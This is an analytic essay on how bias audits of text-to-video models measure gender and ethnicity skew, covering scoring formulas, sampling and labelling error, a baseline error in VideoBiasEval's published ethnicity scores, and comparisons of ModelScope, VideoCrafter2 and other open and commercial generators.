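This example is a bad case because it gives all the errors from other groups the same label. If those errors were spread evenly over the six wrong labels, about 178 videos would carry the Middle Eastern label, or 1.8%. Errors can also make a small group look even smaller, for example if a labeller calls most ambiguous figures White.

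An auditor who knows the error rate $e$ can correct the first kind of distortion. If $q$ is the measured share, the real share is

$$\pi = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}$$

which gives 1% for the table above. But the correction is fragile. If the auditor believes the error rate is 4% when it is really 5%, the estimate comes out at about 2.1%, twice the true figure.

If a group appears in 1% of VideoBiasEval's 420 person-only videos, that is about four videos, and wrongly giving its label to 5% of the rest would add about 21. The published results suggest that this error rate was much lower for some groups. Cai and colleagues report no recognizable Indian or Southeast Asian figures in ModelScope's person-only videos. If the labellers had wrongly assigned the Indian label to even 1% of the videos, independently each time, the chance of seeing none in 420 would be about 1.5%. The more plausible error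 is that they missed people from these groups. Labelling every Southeast Asian figure as East Asian, for example, would also give a Southeast Asian count of zero.

Labelling errors are much less likely to overturn the finding of a White majority. The labellers marked more than nine in ten of ModelScope's person-only figures as White. Even if they had wrongly given that label to one video in six, about the mismatch rate in the validation sample, roughly three quarters of the figures would still be White.

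Small differences between models should be interpreted more carefully, because some videos are easier to label than others. The ethnicity label changed between frames in 43% of VCM-VC2's clips, but in 17% after reward tuning with HPSv2.1. The tuned model may generate more consistent people, or clearer faces that are easier to label. In the second case, the measured mix of ethnicities could change even if human viewers saw no difference. Human labels for a few hundred person-only videos from each model would help separate the two explanations, provided the people labelling them didn't see the prompts or know which model made each video.

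## Turning labels into bias scores

Once every video has a label, an auditor needs a number that summarises the labels. The audits use different formulas, so one set of videos can score 0.4, 0.6 or 0.021 for gender. The examples below use ten videos made from a single prompt, seven showing a man and three showing a woman.

### Gender scores

For VideoBiasEval, Cai and colleagues subtract the number of women from the number of men and divide by the total:

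$$PBS_G = \frac{N_{man} - N_{woman}}{N_{man} + N_{woman}} = \frac{7 - 3}{10} = 0.4$$

This gender score runs from −1 (all women) through 0 (balance) to +1 (all men). The share of men is (1 + PBS_G)/2, which is 70% here. A score of 0.8 means that nine in every ten videos show men, not eight.

VBench++ measures only the distance from an even gender split. The share of men is 0.2 above one half and the share of women is 0.2 below it, so the score is 1 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6. The score always equals 1 − |PBS_G|, so 1 means an even split and 0 means that only one gender appeared.

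Zhong and colleagues use a "video fair ratio", which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the observed shares $p$ and an even split $q$:

$$VFR = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

$KL(p\,\|\,m)$ is the sum of $p_i \ln(p_i/m_i)$ over the two genders. With $p$ = (0.7, 0.3), $q$ = (0.5, 0.5) and $m$ = (0.6, 0.4), $KL(p\,\|\,m)$ is 0.0216 and $KL(q\,\|\,m)$ is 0.0204, so their average is about 0.021. Despite the name, a lower ratio is fairer. The average reaches its maximum of about 0.216 when only one gender appears.

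Near balance, the video fair ratio grows roughly with the square of VideoBiasEval's gender score, PBS_G. When the share of men falls from seven in ten to six in ten, PBS_G halves from 0.4 to 0.2, but the video fair ratio falls by about three quarters, from 0.021 to 0.005. A debiasing method can therefore look much more effective on the video fair ratio than on PBS_G.

VMDT has three scores. For a group $d$, Potter and colleagues define the stereotype score F1 as the average gap between that group's share and the share of each other group:

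$$F_1(d) = \operatorname*{mean}_{d' \neq d}\,\big[P(d) - P(d')\big]$$

With two genders there is only one gap, so F1 for men is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the same as PBS_G. F2 applies the same formula to prompts about hiring, admissions and loans. If seven of ten videos about a male and a female candidate show the man getting hired, F2 is also 0.4.

The third score, O, is the share of videos from history prompts in which the label contradicts the recorded gender or race. If three of ten videos of the American Founding Fathers show women, O is 0.3. Potter and colleagues call this "overkill fairness", but the score doesn't distinguish a misplaced attempt at diversity from an ordinary mistake. If a historical group consisted of women, a model that showed a man by default would also raise O. O would also rise if FairFace, the face classifier that supplies VMDT's labels, mislabeled a historically accurate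 video.

VEAT's effect size doesn't come from a count at all. For each video, Sun and colleagues take its average similarity to a reference set of men and subtract its average similarity to a reference set of women. To score one occupation, they divide the mean of these differences by their standard deviation across the videos. They treat 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as the thresholds for small, medium and large associations. (When they compare two sets of videos, they divide the gap between the two means by the standard deviation over both sets.)

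The effect size can change even when the number of men and women on screen stays the same. Suppose the videos show seven men and three women, and the difference is +0.02 for every man and −0.02 for every woman. The mean is 0.008, the standard deviation is about 0.018, and the effect size is about 0.4. Now suppose a work uniform makes every figure look slightly more like the women in the reference set, which lowers each difference by 0.01. The effect size becomes slightly negative. This is probably why Sora's doctors scored as nearly neutral. The effect size also depends on how varied the videos are, because a smaller spread in the differences gives a larger score for the same mean.

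| Score | Seven men, three women | Three men, seven women | Balance | Only men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBS_G | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| VBench++ gender score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Video fair ratio | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.216 |
| F1 or F2 for men | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| VEAT effect size | depends on the images | depends on the images | usually near 0 | positive, no fixed maximum |

The VBench++ score and the video fair ratio are the same whichever gender is in the majority, so a reader has to find the counts to know whether nurses were mostly women or mostly men.

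Signed scores have a different weakness, which is that opposite biases can cancel out when averaged. If a model shows only men lifting and only women baking, its two PBS_G values are +1 and −1 and the average is 0, as if the model were perfectly balanced. Its average VBench++ score would also be 0, but on that scale 0 is the worst possible score. VideoBiasEval's headline figures are signed averages over 42 verbs, so when a model's average moves toward zero, it's worth checking whether the scores for individual verbs did too. Publishing the average absolute score next to the signed average would show this.

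### How much ten videos can show

If seven of ten videos show men, the 95% interval for the model's underlying share of men runs from about 40% to 89%, using the Wilson method, which suits small samples. On the PBS_G scale that is roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the model might favor men strongly for this verb or favor women slightly.

With ten videos per verb, a perfectly balanced model would produce a split of 7:3 or worse, in either direction, about 34% of the time. About 14 of 42 verbs would then have an absolute gender score of at least 0.4 by chance. A ranking of the "most biased" verbs will therefore contain a lot of noise, and single-verb scores can at most suggest which verbs to retest with more seeds.

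Unsigned scores can also overstate bias in small samples, because chance can only push them away from balance. With ten videos per prompt, a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.75 on VBench++'s gender score, where the ideal is 1. A real model that scores 0.75 may have no bias, or it may have opposite biases on a few prompts. Chance would add only about 0.002 to the video fair ratio in FAIRT2V, because there are 60 videos per occupation.

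Averages over many verbs are much more precise. VideoBiasEval has 420 videos per ethnicity. If 70% of them show men, the 95% interval is about 66% to 74%, or 0.4 ± 0.09 in PBS_G. Combining all seven ethnicities gives 2,940 videos and a margin of about 0.03. These margins cover only random variation from the starting noise, not labelling errors or prompt wording.

To compare two models, Cai and colleagues subtract one model's score from the other's for each verb and run a paired test on the differences. Pairing helps because a verb that leans male in both models doesn't add noise to the comparison. They report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were the same, and Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across verbs. Comparing two models can involve 14 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, an average of 0.7 of them would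 look significant even if the models were the same, so a single p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence.

### Stability within a video

Temporal attribute stability (TAS) is the share of a video's frames whose label matches the label for the whole video. If the video's label is "man" and 12 of its 16 frames carry that label, its TAS is 0.75. Cai and colleagues also report the share of videos with "perfect stability", where every frame matches.

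They describe a low TAS as a sign that the figure's identity flickers. A labeller can also lower the score if its output changes as the face turns, blurs or moves into shadow. The results for VCM-VC2 suggest that the labellers cause some of the label changes. The ethnicity label changed in 43% of its videos, but the gender label changed in only about 12%. If the generated people were often turning into someone else, the gender label would probably change more often.

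TAS for gender and TAS for ethnicity also have different minimums. With one labeller and two possible labels, the majority label must cover at least half the frames, so TAS for gender can't fall below 0.5. A labeller that tossed a coin for each of 16 frames would still average about 0.6. With seven ethnicity labels, the most common one could cover as few as three of the 16 frames, for a TAS of about 0.19.

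A high TAS doesn't show that the label is right, since a labeller that makes the same mistake in all 16 frames produces a perfect 1.

### Ethnicity scores

Now suppose that seven of the ten videos show a White person and three an East Asian person. VideoBiasEval's ethnicity deviation score is a group's share minus the share it would have if all groups were equal:

$$RDS_e = P_e - \frac{1}{|E|}$$

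Cai and colleagues use seven groups, so the equal share is 1/7, or 0.143. White people score 0.7 − 0.143 = 0.557 and East Asian people 0.157. The five groups that never appeared score −0.143 each. The seven scores always add up to zero because the actual shares and the equal shares each add up to 1.

The diversity index (SDI) summarises the whole mix in one number:

$$SDI = 1 - \sum_{e} P_e^2 = 1 - 0.49 - 0.09 = 0.42$$

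SDI is the probability that two videos drawn at random, with replacement, show different groups. Cai and colleagues calculate it for each verb and then average the results. Seven equal groups would give 0.857, but ten videos can't be divided evenly among seven groups, so the maximum is 0.84. SDI doesn't identify the majority group, so it would still be 0.42 if seven figures were Black and three Latino.

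VMDT's F1 also works for race, which has four groups. In the same ten videos, White people score 0.7 minus the average of 0.3, 0 and 0, which is 0.6. Black people never appear, so they score −0.333, the lowest possible score for a racial group. Gender and age have only two categories each, so a group that never appears scores −1. An F1 of −0.333 therefore means that a racial group is absent, but for women it would mean that they made up a third of the figures. A racial group's share is (1 + 3 × F1)/4.

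F2 works differently for race. Potter and colleagues report values as low as −0.83, which would be impossible if they had compared each group's share with the other three across all the videos. They presumably compared only the two groups named in each prompt.

To score skin tone, VBench++ subtracts one third from each band's share, squares the results, adds them, and subtracts the square root of the total from 1. Seven light figures, three medium and none dark would score about 0.50. Ten light figures would still score about 0.18, while ten men would score 0 for gender. A model's skin-tone score can therefore look better than its gender score even when its output is as lopsided as possible on both. Like SDI, the skin-tone score doesn't show which group dominates.

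Cai and colleagues reuse the names PBS_G, RDS and SDI when they test reward models, but the values have different meanings because they are calculated from reward scores instead of counts of people. For gender, the researchers standardise the reward scores (subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation), then subtract the average for images of women from the average for images of men. A PBS_G of 0.6 means that images of men score 0.6 standard deviations higher on average. The value can exceed 1 and can't be converted to a share of men.

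For ethnicity, the softmax function turns the seven average reward scores into shares by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. This keeps the shares close together. If one group's images scored half a standard deviation above all the others, its share would be only about 22%, and SDI would be 0.851, almost the maximum. An SDI of about 0.85 is therefore poor evidence that a reward model is fair.

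### The wrong baseline in the published ethnicity scores

An RDS measured against seven groups can't fall below −0.143, because a group's share of videos can't be negative. Yet VideoBiasEval's published tables contain many scores near −0.2 and some even lower.

The error is visible in ModelScope's scores, where five groups have a printed score and Indian and Southeast Asian people, who never appeared, have a dash. The five scores add up to exactly zero, which is possible only if the baseline was 1/5. With a baseline of 1/7, they would add up to 1 − 5/7, or about 0.286. The calculation most likely counted only the groups that had appeared.

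| Group | Printed RDS | Share if the baseline was 1/7 | Share if it was 1/5 | Videos out of 420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.7690 | 91.2% | 96.9% | 407 |
| East Asian | −0.1810 | −3.8% | 1.9% | 8 |
| Black | −0.1952 | −5.2% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Latino | −0.1952 | −5.2% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Middle Eastern | −0.1976 | −5.5% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 71.4% | 100% | 420 |

With a baseline of 1/7, four groups would have appeared in a negative number of videos. If the baseline is 1/5, every group's share comes to a whole number of videos, and the shares add up to 420, the number of person-only videos per model.

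The text of the paper contains the same mistake. Cai and colleagues explain that an RDS of 0.769 means a group appears in 0.769 + 0.143, or about 91.2%, of the videos. That is ModelScope's score for White people, but their correct share is 96.9% (407 of 420 videos). Sampling error doesn't explain the difference, since the 95% interval around the correct share runs from about 95% to 98%. By the paper's definition, the score should have been 0.826.

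The diversity index supports the correction. ModelScope's published SDI is 0.0538. A verb with one non-White figure in ten videos has an SDI of 0.18, and a verb with two from the same group has 0.32. If nine verbs had one such figure and two verbs had two, there would be 13 non-White videos in total, and the average SDI over 42 verbs would be 0.0538. Other arrangements of the 13 give similar values. A White share of 91.2% would mean 37 non-White videos, and the average SDI would be about 0.16 if no verb had more than one.

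The error matters most when comparing models, because the number of groups that appear varies. A model with 90% White figures would score 0.70 if five groups appeared and 0.40 if only two did. The second model leaves out more groups, but its published score looks much better. The same problem affects T2V-Turbo within the paper. Its score for White people is 0.638 in the main results, where four groups have scores, and 0.555 in the significance tests, where three do. Both scores correspond to a share of 88.8%. A drop in the published White score may therefore reflect only a change of baseline, even if the p-value is very small.

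The repair is simple:

$$P_e = RDS_e + \frac{1}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups with a printed score, provided those scores add up to zero within rounding. In the significance tests, VideoCrafter2 has only three printed scores, and they add up to 0.386. Using $k = 3$ would add 1/3 to its White score of 0.686, giving a share of 101.9%. The main results list five groups for the same model, and those scores do add up to zero, so $k$ is 5.

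The dashes should also be replaced with −0.143, the lowest possible RDS, because a group that never appears has a share of 0%. Cai and colleagues treat the score as impossible to compute in these cases. If a group appears in none of the 420 videos, the model's underlying rate for that group is probably below about 0.7%, assuming the labeller would have recognised its members.

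## What ModelScope, VideoCrafter2 and their reward-tuned versions show

The four released models that Cai and colleagues audited mostly show men, and mostly White people. When a prompt named an ethnicity but no gender, ModelScope showed about three men for every woman, VideoCrafter2 about seven and T2V-Turbo about eleven. When the prompt named neither, the labellers marked at least 88% of each model's figures as White.

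### Gender when the prompt names an ethnicity

The table gives the percentage of videos that show a man, calculated from the published gender scores. Each percentage for a single ethnic group is based on about 420 videos, so its margin of error is roughly two to four percentage points.

| Ethnicity in the prompt | ModelScope | InstructVideo | VideoCrafter2 | T2V-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 78% | 78% | 87% | 94% |
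| Black | 70% | 76% | 81% | 90% |
| Latino | 82% | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| East Asian | 72% | 71% | 85% | 89% |
| Southeast Asian | 73% | 75% | 91% | 95% |
| Indian | 70% | 74% | 90% | 89% |
| Middle Eastern | 74% | 77% | 88% | 88% |
| Average | 74% | 76% | 88% | 92% |
| Average gender score (PBS_G) | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Men are the majority in every ethnic group in every model's videos. The share of men differs between the most and least male groups by about 12 percentage points in the first three models and 8 in T2V-Turbo. In VideoCrafter2's videos, women make up 19% of Black figures but only 7% of Latino ones.

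All four models generate the highest share of men for Latino people, which may be partly due to the word itself. "Latino" can refer to a person of any gender, but English captions often use "Latina" for a woman, so a text encoder trained on captions could associate "Latino" with men. Running the same prompts with "Latin American person" would test this.

The paper's main results list a gender score of 0.8599 for Latino people in T2V-Turbo, the same as in VideoCrafter2. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the significance tests list 0.921, and the published average of 0.8306 can only be reproduced with that value. The table above uses 0.921, which means that the number of Latina women fell from about 29 in 420 videos with VideoCrafter2 to about 17 with T2V-Turbo.

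These averages leave little room for opposite biases to cancel out. With an average of 0.83, T2V-Turbo could have shown only women for at most three of the 42 verbs. The limit is five verbs for VideoCrafter2 and ten for ModelScope.

Prompts that just say "a person" have no gender scores, so the White row is probably the closest estimate for them. If its shares applied to these prompts, White men would make up about 76% of the people in the resulting ModelScope videos and about 83% in the T2V-Turbo videos.

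### Differences between actions

The paper charts its results for individual verbs, with one chart for each ethnic group and pair of models. In an early draft, Cai and colleagues ordered the verbs around each chart, apparently by the base model's gender score, from the fewest men to the most. This order ranks the verbs but does not give their scores.

"Stretch" is among the three least male verbs in all 14 charts, and "bake" is among the three least male in all seven ModelScope charts. With ten videos per verb, a verb's position in one chart means little, but the same verb is very unlikely to land near the bottom of all 14 by chance. The cause could still be the setting rather than the verb, since each verb has only one context.

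At the other end of VideoCrafter2's charts, long runs of verbs are in alphabetical order, which is what a sorting program would produce if their scores were tied. The most likely tie is at the maximum score, with a man in all ten videos. If so, VideoCrafter2 showed no women for 10 of the 42 verbs when the prompt asked for a Black person, 15 for a White person, and 23 for an Indian or Latino person. ModelScope's charts end in alphabetical runs of no more than five verbs.

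Fishing and laughing are in that final run for all seven ethnic groups, so VideoCrafter2 apparently showed 70 men fishing and 70 men laughing. Laughing, unlike fishing, has no masculine reputation, so the model seems to show men unless the prompt strongly suggests a woman.

The gender associated with some verbs also differs between models, so a list of stereotyped actions from one model is a poor guide to another. Driving is among the three least male verbs in VideoCrafter2's charts for Southeast Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern people, but it is the most male verb in ModelScope's charts for East Asian and Latino people. VideoCrafter2's least male verb for White people is, surprisingly, "kick".

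### Ethnicity when the prompt names none

After correcting the baseline error in the published ethnicity scores, the 420 person-only videos from each model divide as follows:

| Label | ModelScope | InstructVideo | VideoCrafter2 | T2V-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 407 (97%) | 413 (98%) | 374 (89%) | 373 (89%) |
| East Asian | 8 | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| Middle Eastern | 1 | 2 | 19 | 43 |
| Black | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
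| Latino | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Indian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Southeast Asian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diversity index (SDI) | 0.054 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.112 |

Equal shares would give each group 60 videos per model, or 240 of the 1,680 videos across all four models. The labellers found seven Black figures. They found no Indian or Southeast Asian figures, although India and Southeast Asia together have about a quarter of the world's population. Mislabelling Southeast Asian figures as East Asian can't explain much of this absence, because ModelScope and InstructVideo showed so few East Asian figures.

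These groups are missing when prompts don't specify ethnicity, but that doesn't mean the models can't show them. In the paper's sample videos, T2V-Turbo produced an Indian man and a Southeast Asian woman when the prompts asked for them.

The diversity index also indicates how the non-White figures are spread across the 42 verbs. If VideoCrafter2's 46 non-White figures were scattered at random, its index would be about 0.18. The published value is 0.125, so they must be concentrated under certain verbs. T2V-Turbo's are concentrated too, with an index of 0.112 compared with about 0.18 for random scattering. ModelScope's index is almost exactly what random scattering would produce, though it has only 13 non-White figures.

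In the VideoCrafter2 family, the rest of the prompt seems to influence the ethnicity of the people shown. A few scenes account for much of the diversity, and most of the others probably show White people nearly every time. An auditor who chose different scenes could get a noticeably different share of White people.

### Did the reward-tuned models become more biased?

Cai and colleagues write that reward tuning appears to amplify the male skew in both pairs of models, but their significance tests support this only for VideoCrafter2 and T2V-Turbo. The average gender score rose by 0.072 from VideoCrafter2 to T2V-Turbo (p = 0.009). It rose by 0.048 from ModelScope to InstructVideo (p = 0.11), which could easily be due to chance.

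These data don't establish that the two tunings had different effects. The published effect sizes imply a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.13 for T2V-Turbo's increase and −0.01 to 0.11 for InstructVideo's. Both intervals are compatible with a rise of three or four percentage points in the share of men. Even a small effect of InstructVideo's tuning on people would be interesting, because its prompts described only animals, but the data don't establish one.

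The results for separate ethnic groups are less even:

| Ethnicity in the prompt | InstructVideo: change in gender score | p | T2V-Turbo: change in gender score | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.010 | 0.83 | +0.123 | 0.003 |
| Black | +0.120 | 0.003 | +0.193 | 0.0001 |
| Latino | +0.042 | 0.35 | +0.062 | 0.007 |
| East Asian | −0.012 | 0.84 | +0.079 | 0.09 |
| Southeast Asian | +0.041 | 0.40 | +0.066 | 0.07 |
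| Indian | +0.094 | 0.03 | −0.027 | 0.60 |
| Middle Eastern | +0.056 | 0.23 | +0.011 | 0.77 |

The clearest change in both pairs is for Black people. VideoCrafter2 showed about 80 Black women in 420 videos, and T2V-Turbo showed 40. Both base models had their lowest gender score for this group, and the lowest of seven noisy scores tends to rise when measured again, but that effect is probably too small to explain a halving. InstructVideo's increase for Indian people is weaker evidence, because one p-value around 0.03 is unsurprising among the 14 tests on this pair.

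Gender balance varied less between ethnic groups in T2V-Turbo, mainly because Black figures became nearly as likely to be male as figures from the other groups. This would count as progress under a fairness measure that only compared ethnic groups with one another.

The ethnicity results need more correction. The White share is about 89% in both VideoCrafter2 and T2V-Turbo, but the same baseline error led Cai and colleagues to report that T2V-Turbo reduces White dominance, with a White score of 0.64 against VideoCrafter2's 0.69. After correction, the main results and the significance tests agree to within two videos for every group that appears in both.

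The significance tests can't be taken at face value either, since the baseline moved from 1/5 to 1/3 between the two models. That subtracts an extra 0.133 from every verb's difference but leaves the spread across verbs unchanged, so the published figures contain enough information to redo the tests. Dividing the printed change by the printed effect size $d$ gives the standard deviation $s$ across verbs, and then

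$$t = \frac{\Delta + 0.133}{s/\sqrt{42}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the printed change. For Middle Eastern people, $s$ = 0.079/0.459 = 0.172 and the corrected change is −0.079 + 0.133 = +0.054, which gives $t$ = 2.05.

| Group | Printed change | Printed p | Corrected change | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.131 | 0.0001 | +0.002 | about 0.9 |
| East Asian | −0.176 | below 0.0001 | −0.043 | about 0.09 |
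| Middle Eastern | −0.079 | 0.005 | +0.054 | about 0.05 |

The highly significant fall in White representation disappears. The Middle Eastern share, which seemed to fall, actually rose.

The make-up of the other 11% did change. East Asian figures fell from 21 in VideoCrafter2 to 3 in T2V-Turbo, while Middle Eastern figures rose from 19 to 43. The corrected tests compare verb by verb and find much weaker evidence for these shifts, because a few verbs supply so many of the figures. A test that treated all 420 videos as independent would find both shifts highly significant. The published effect size implies that at least five of VideoCrafter2's 21 East Asian figures came from a single verb. A change in T2V-Turbo's default for two or three scenes could account for most of the East Asian decline. A labeller might also read a dark beard as Middle Eastern, in which case some of the new Middle Eastern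 figures could be men whom human viewers would call White or Latino.

The corrected figures don't support the trade-off that Cai and colleagues suggest, in which tuning reduces bias toward White people but also reduces diversity. The figures show no reduction in the White share, and the small drop in the diversity index isn't significant (p = 0.49).

The InstructVideo comparison doesn't have the baseline problem, because five groups appeared in both models' videos. White figures rose from 407 to 413 (p = 0.24) and the diversity index halved (p = 0.17). East Asian figures fell from 8 to 1, which is nominally significant (p = 0.03) but a difference of only seven videos. Because 97% of ModelScope's figures were already White, the share had little room to rise, and an audit of this size could easily miss a further skew.

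Distillation, rather than the rewards, could also have caused some of T2V-Turbo's changes.

### Comparing the two families

The gender difference between the two base models is larger than the average gender change in either reward-tuned version. VideoCrafter2's gender score is 0.28 higher than ModelScope's, far beyond the sampling error, and its share of men is higher for every ethnicity. But VideoCrafter2 also shows more than three times as many non-White people when the prompt doesn't specify ethnicity, so which model is more biased depends on whether one is measuring gender or ethnicity bias.

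VideoCrafter2's stronger male skew may come from the Midjourney pictures it was trained on last, but this can't be confirmed from the comparison. The two models were also trained on different collections of web images, and Cai and colleagues ran each with its developers' own code, so settings such as the guidance scale may differ too.

Picture quality is another possible explanation, because ModelScope's small, soft frames are harder to label. If the labellers guessed at random whenever a figure was unclear, ModelScope would look more balanced than it is. But to make a true share of 88% men look like 74%, they would have had to guess on more than a third of the videos. The human check found gender mismatches in only 1% of its sample, so picture quality is unlikely to explain most of the gender gap. It could explain more of the ethnicity gap, since ethnicity is harder to label and the difference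 is only 33 videos.

A cleaner test would compare VideoCrafter2 just before and just after its training on the Midjourney pictures, using the same prompts, seeds and guidance. Since the architecture and earlier training data would be identical, any change in who appears in the videos would have to come from that last stage of training.

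## How other open and commercial models compare

ModelScope and VideoCrafter2 show mostly men, which is common among open models. In VMDT, all four open models showed more men than women, but two of the commercial models showed the reverse. White people were the largest group in the videos of all seven models, open and commercial. Audits of the same model have found skews of different sizes.

### Seven models with the same prompts

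Potter and colleagues gave their 564 stereotype prompts to VideoCrafter2, three other open models (CogVideoX-5B, OpenSora 1.2 and Vchitect-2.0) and three commercial models from Luma AI, Pika and Amazon. The table gives the F1 scores for men and White people, with the share of people shown that each score implies. Equal shares would be 50% for men and, because VMDT uses four racial groups, 25% for White people.

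| Model | F1 for men | Men | F1 for White people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 0.310 | 66% | 0.493 | 62% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.500 | 75% | 0.217 | 41% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 0.451 | 73% | 0.724 | 79% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 0.374 | 69% | 0.468 | 60% |
| Luma | −0.230 | 38% | 0.590 | 69% |
| Pika | −0.234 | 38% | 0.609 | 71% |
| Nova Reel (Amazon) | 0.104 | 55% | 0.232 | 42% |

The gender ranking of the open models depends on very few videos. The overall score for men is a plain average of five subject areas, and one of them, technology, has only four prompts, or 16 videos per model. CogVideoX-5B and OpenSora 1.2 both showed only men there. Without technology, the share of men is between 66% and 69% for all four open models, which is hardly a ranking at all. (CogVideoX-5B's racial shares for technology are exact ninths, so the face classifier may have found as few as nine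 usable faces.)

The racial differences are more robust, but they also vary by subject. CogVideoX-5B showed White people in about 66% of its videos of activities, but in only 24% of its videos of flattering traits such as honesty and creativity, where Black people were the largest group at 41%. South Asian people were the largest group in Vchitect-2.0's education videos, at 44%. Open models therefore don't always show a White majority, and an audit that used only one kind of prompt could miss the exceptions.

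The paper's healthcare scores for Vchitect-2.0 are probably a copying error, since all four racial scores match VideoCrafter2's to three decimal places. Vchitect-2.0's overall White score of 0.468 also implies a White healthcare score of about 0.61, not the printed 0.711. The table above uses the overall score, so the error doesn't affect it.

Luma and Pika both showed women in about 62% of their videos, and Pika did so in 80% of its videos about flattering traits. But about 70% of the people in each model's videos were White, so a model can avoid favoring men and still favor White people. The cause is hard to establish from outside the companies.

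Potter and colleagues took their prompts from an earlier benchmark for image generators so they could compare the two kinds of model. The image generators had no consistent skew toward men or White people, and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 often favored Indian people. Potter and colleagues suggest that video models are at an earlier stage of development and that their fairness has had less attention. That may be right, but the models also come from different companies and use different training data, and the results for Luma and Pika don't fit a simple explanation based on video alone.

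The paper's findings on model size come from the 19 video question-answering models, not from video generators. One test asked these models how likely a speaker was to have the higher-status job of two, such as doctor rather than nurse. Larger models tended to favor men more (a correlation of 0.55 with size) and older people more (0.66). Two of VideoBiasEval's three labellers were among the 19, so these correlations are a reason not to assume that a bigger labeller would be less stereotyped. The test didn't measure whether a bigger video generator would show more men.

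### Hiring decisions and historical accuracy

VideoCrafter2 has a strongly positive White score for stereotype prompts, but a negative one for prompts about hiring, university admissions and loans.

| Model | F2 for men | F2 for White people | Historical error score (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 0.201 | −0.302 | 0.313 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.148 | −0.140 | 0.300 |
| OpenSora 1.2 | −0.056 | 0.115 | 0.313 |
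| Vchitect-2.0 | −0.007 | −0.020 | 0.282 |
| Luma | 0.236 | 0.349 | 0.315 |
| Pika | −0.691 | 0.334 | 0.319 |
| Nova Reel | −0.191 | 0.174 | 0.446 |

The two scores can have opposite signs because only the stereotype prompts leave race to the model's default. Decision prompts name both groups, so the result may depend on which group's name affects the output more. People who write captions probably mention race more often when the person isn't White. If so, "Black" or "East Asian" could change the output more than "White" does, and the White score would fall below zero even if the model had learned nothing about who gets hired.

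This explanation fits VideoCrafter2 and CogVideoX-5B, and all four open models also had positive hiring scores for Asian people. It doesn't fit OpenSora 1.2 or the commercial models, which still favored White candidates. A simple control would be to name the same two candidates, leave out the job and the decision, and ask for the face of one of them. If the mix of people stayed the same, F2 would be measuring the influence of the words.

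The gender results also change when the prompt names both a man and a woman. OpenSora 1.2 went from 73% men to 47%, and Pika from 38% to about 15%. But some of these averages combine very different results. Luma, for example, showed men in 85% of its admissions videos and about 44% of its hiring videos. The admissions figure comes from only 12 prompts, or 48 videos.

All the open models have a historical error score of about 0.3, or about three contradictions of the historical record per ten videos. The historical content of the prompts must have had some effect, though. If VideoCrafter2 had kept its usual mix of 66% men and 62% White people, only about 41% of its figures would have been White men, assuming that gender and race were independent. The error score for groups such as the Founding Fathers would then have been near 0.6.

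Potter and colleagues see a trade-off between representing groups evenly and getting history right, partly because the image generators had less skew and higher error scores (0.449 to 0.636). Nova Reel fits this pattern, with a fairly even mix of people and the most historical errors of the seven video models. The open models don't fit it, since CogVideoX-5B showed White people about half as often as OpenSora 1.2 but had a slightly lower error score. The evidence for a trade-off among video generators is weak because it comes from only seven models, one of which stands out.

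### Three audits of VideoCrafter2

VBench++ is the most direct check on VideoBiasEval's comparison of ModelScope and VideoCrafter2. Huang and colleagues published bias scores for six video models, most of them from 2023, and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Higher scores mean a more even mix. The third column converts the gender score to the average share of the more common gender for each prompt.

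| Model | Gender score | Share of the more common gender | Skin-tone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter 0.9 | 39.6% | 80% | 17.6% |
| ModelScope | 36.7% | 82% | 28.4% |
| LaVie | 22.9% | 89% | 13.4% |
| CogVideo | 21.6% | 89% | 15.1% |
| Show-1 | 16.7% | 92% | 20.6% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 14.3% | 93% | 30.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (images) | 34.9% | 83% | 33.2% |

The ordering matches VideoBiasEval's, in which VideoCrafter2 was more skewed than ModelScope on gender and slightly more varied in skin tone. In the other audit, VideoCrafter2 also showed more men and a few more non-White people than ModelScope. The agreement on gender is quite strong evidence because the two audits used different prompts and labellers.

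The skin-tone difference is less reliable. The formula's lowest possible score is about 18%, but LaVie, CogVideo and VideoCrafter 0.9 scored below that. The software may have scored prompts as zero when it found no usable face. That would also lower the gender scores and make models that generate poor faces look more biased than they are.

The table also includes Stable Diffusion 2.1, the starting point for both ModelScope and VideoCrafter2. ModelScope's gender score is close to Stable Diffusion's, while VideoCrafter2's is less than half as high. This suggests that much of VideoCrafter2's gender skew arose in its later training, though the scores don't show which stage was responsible.

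VMDT seems to show a smaller skew in VideoCrafter2 than VideoBiasEval does, with 66% men rather than 88%, and 62% White people rather than 89%. Differences in prompt topics explain little of this gap. Even on VMDT's activity prompts, which are the closest to VideoBiasEval's verbs, VideoCrafter2 showed 59% men and 67% White people.

Labelling errors probably can't explain the gender gap either. If the true share of men in the activity videos were 88%, the face classifier would have had to guess at random on about three quarters of them to produce 59%. The prompt wording is a more plausible explanation. VMDT's prompts specify a person's face, which may produce more images of women, whereas VideoBiasEval's describe a whole scene and name an ethnicity. Cai and colleagues already have 420 videos per model from prompts that name no ethnicity. Publishing the gender labels for those videos would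 show how much naming an ethnicity affects the gender split.

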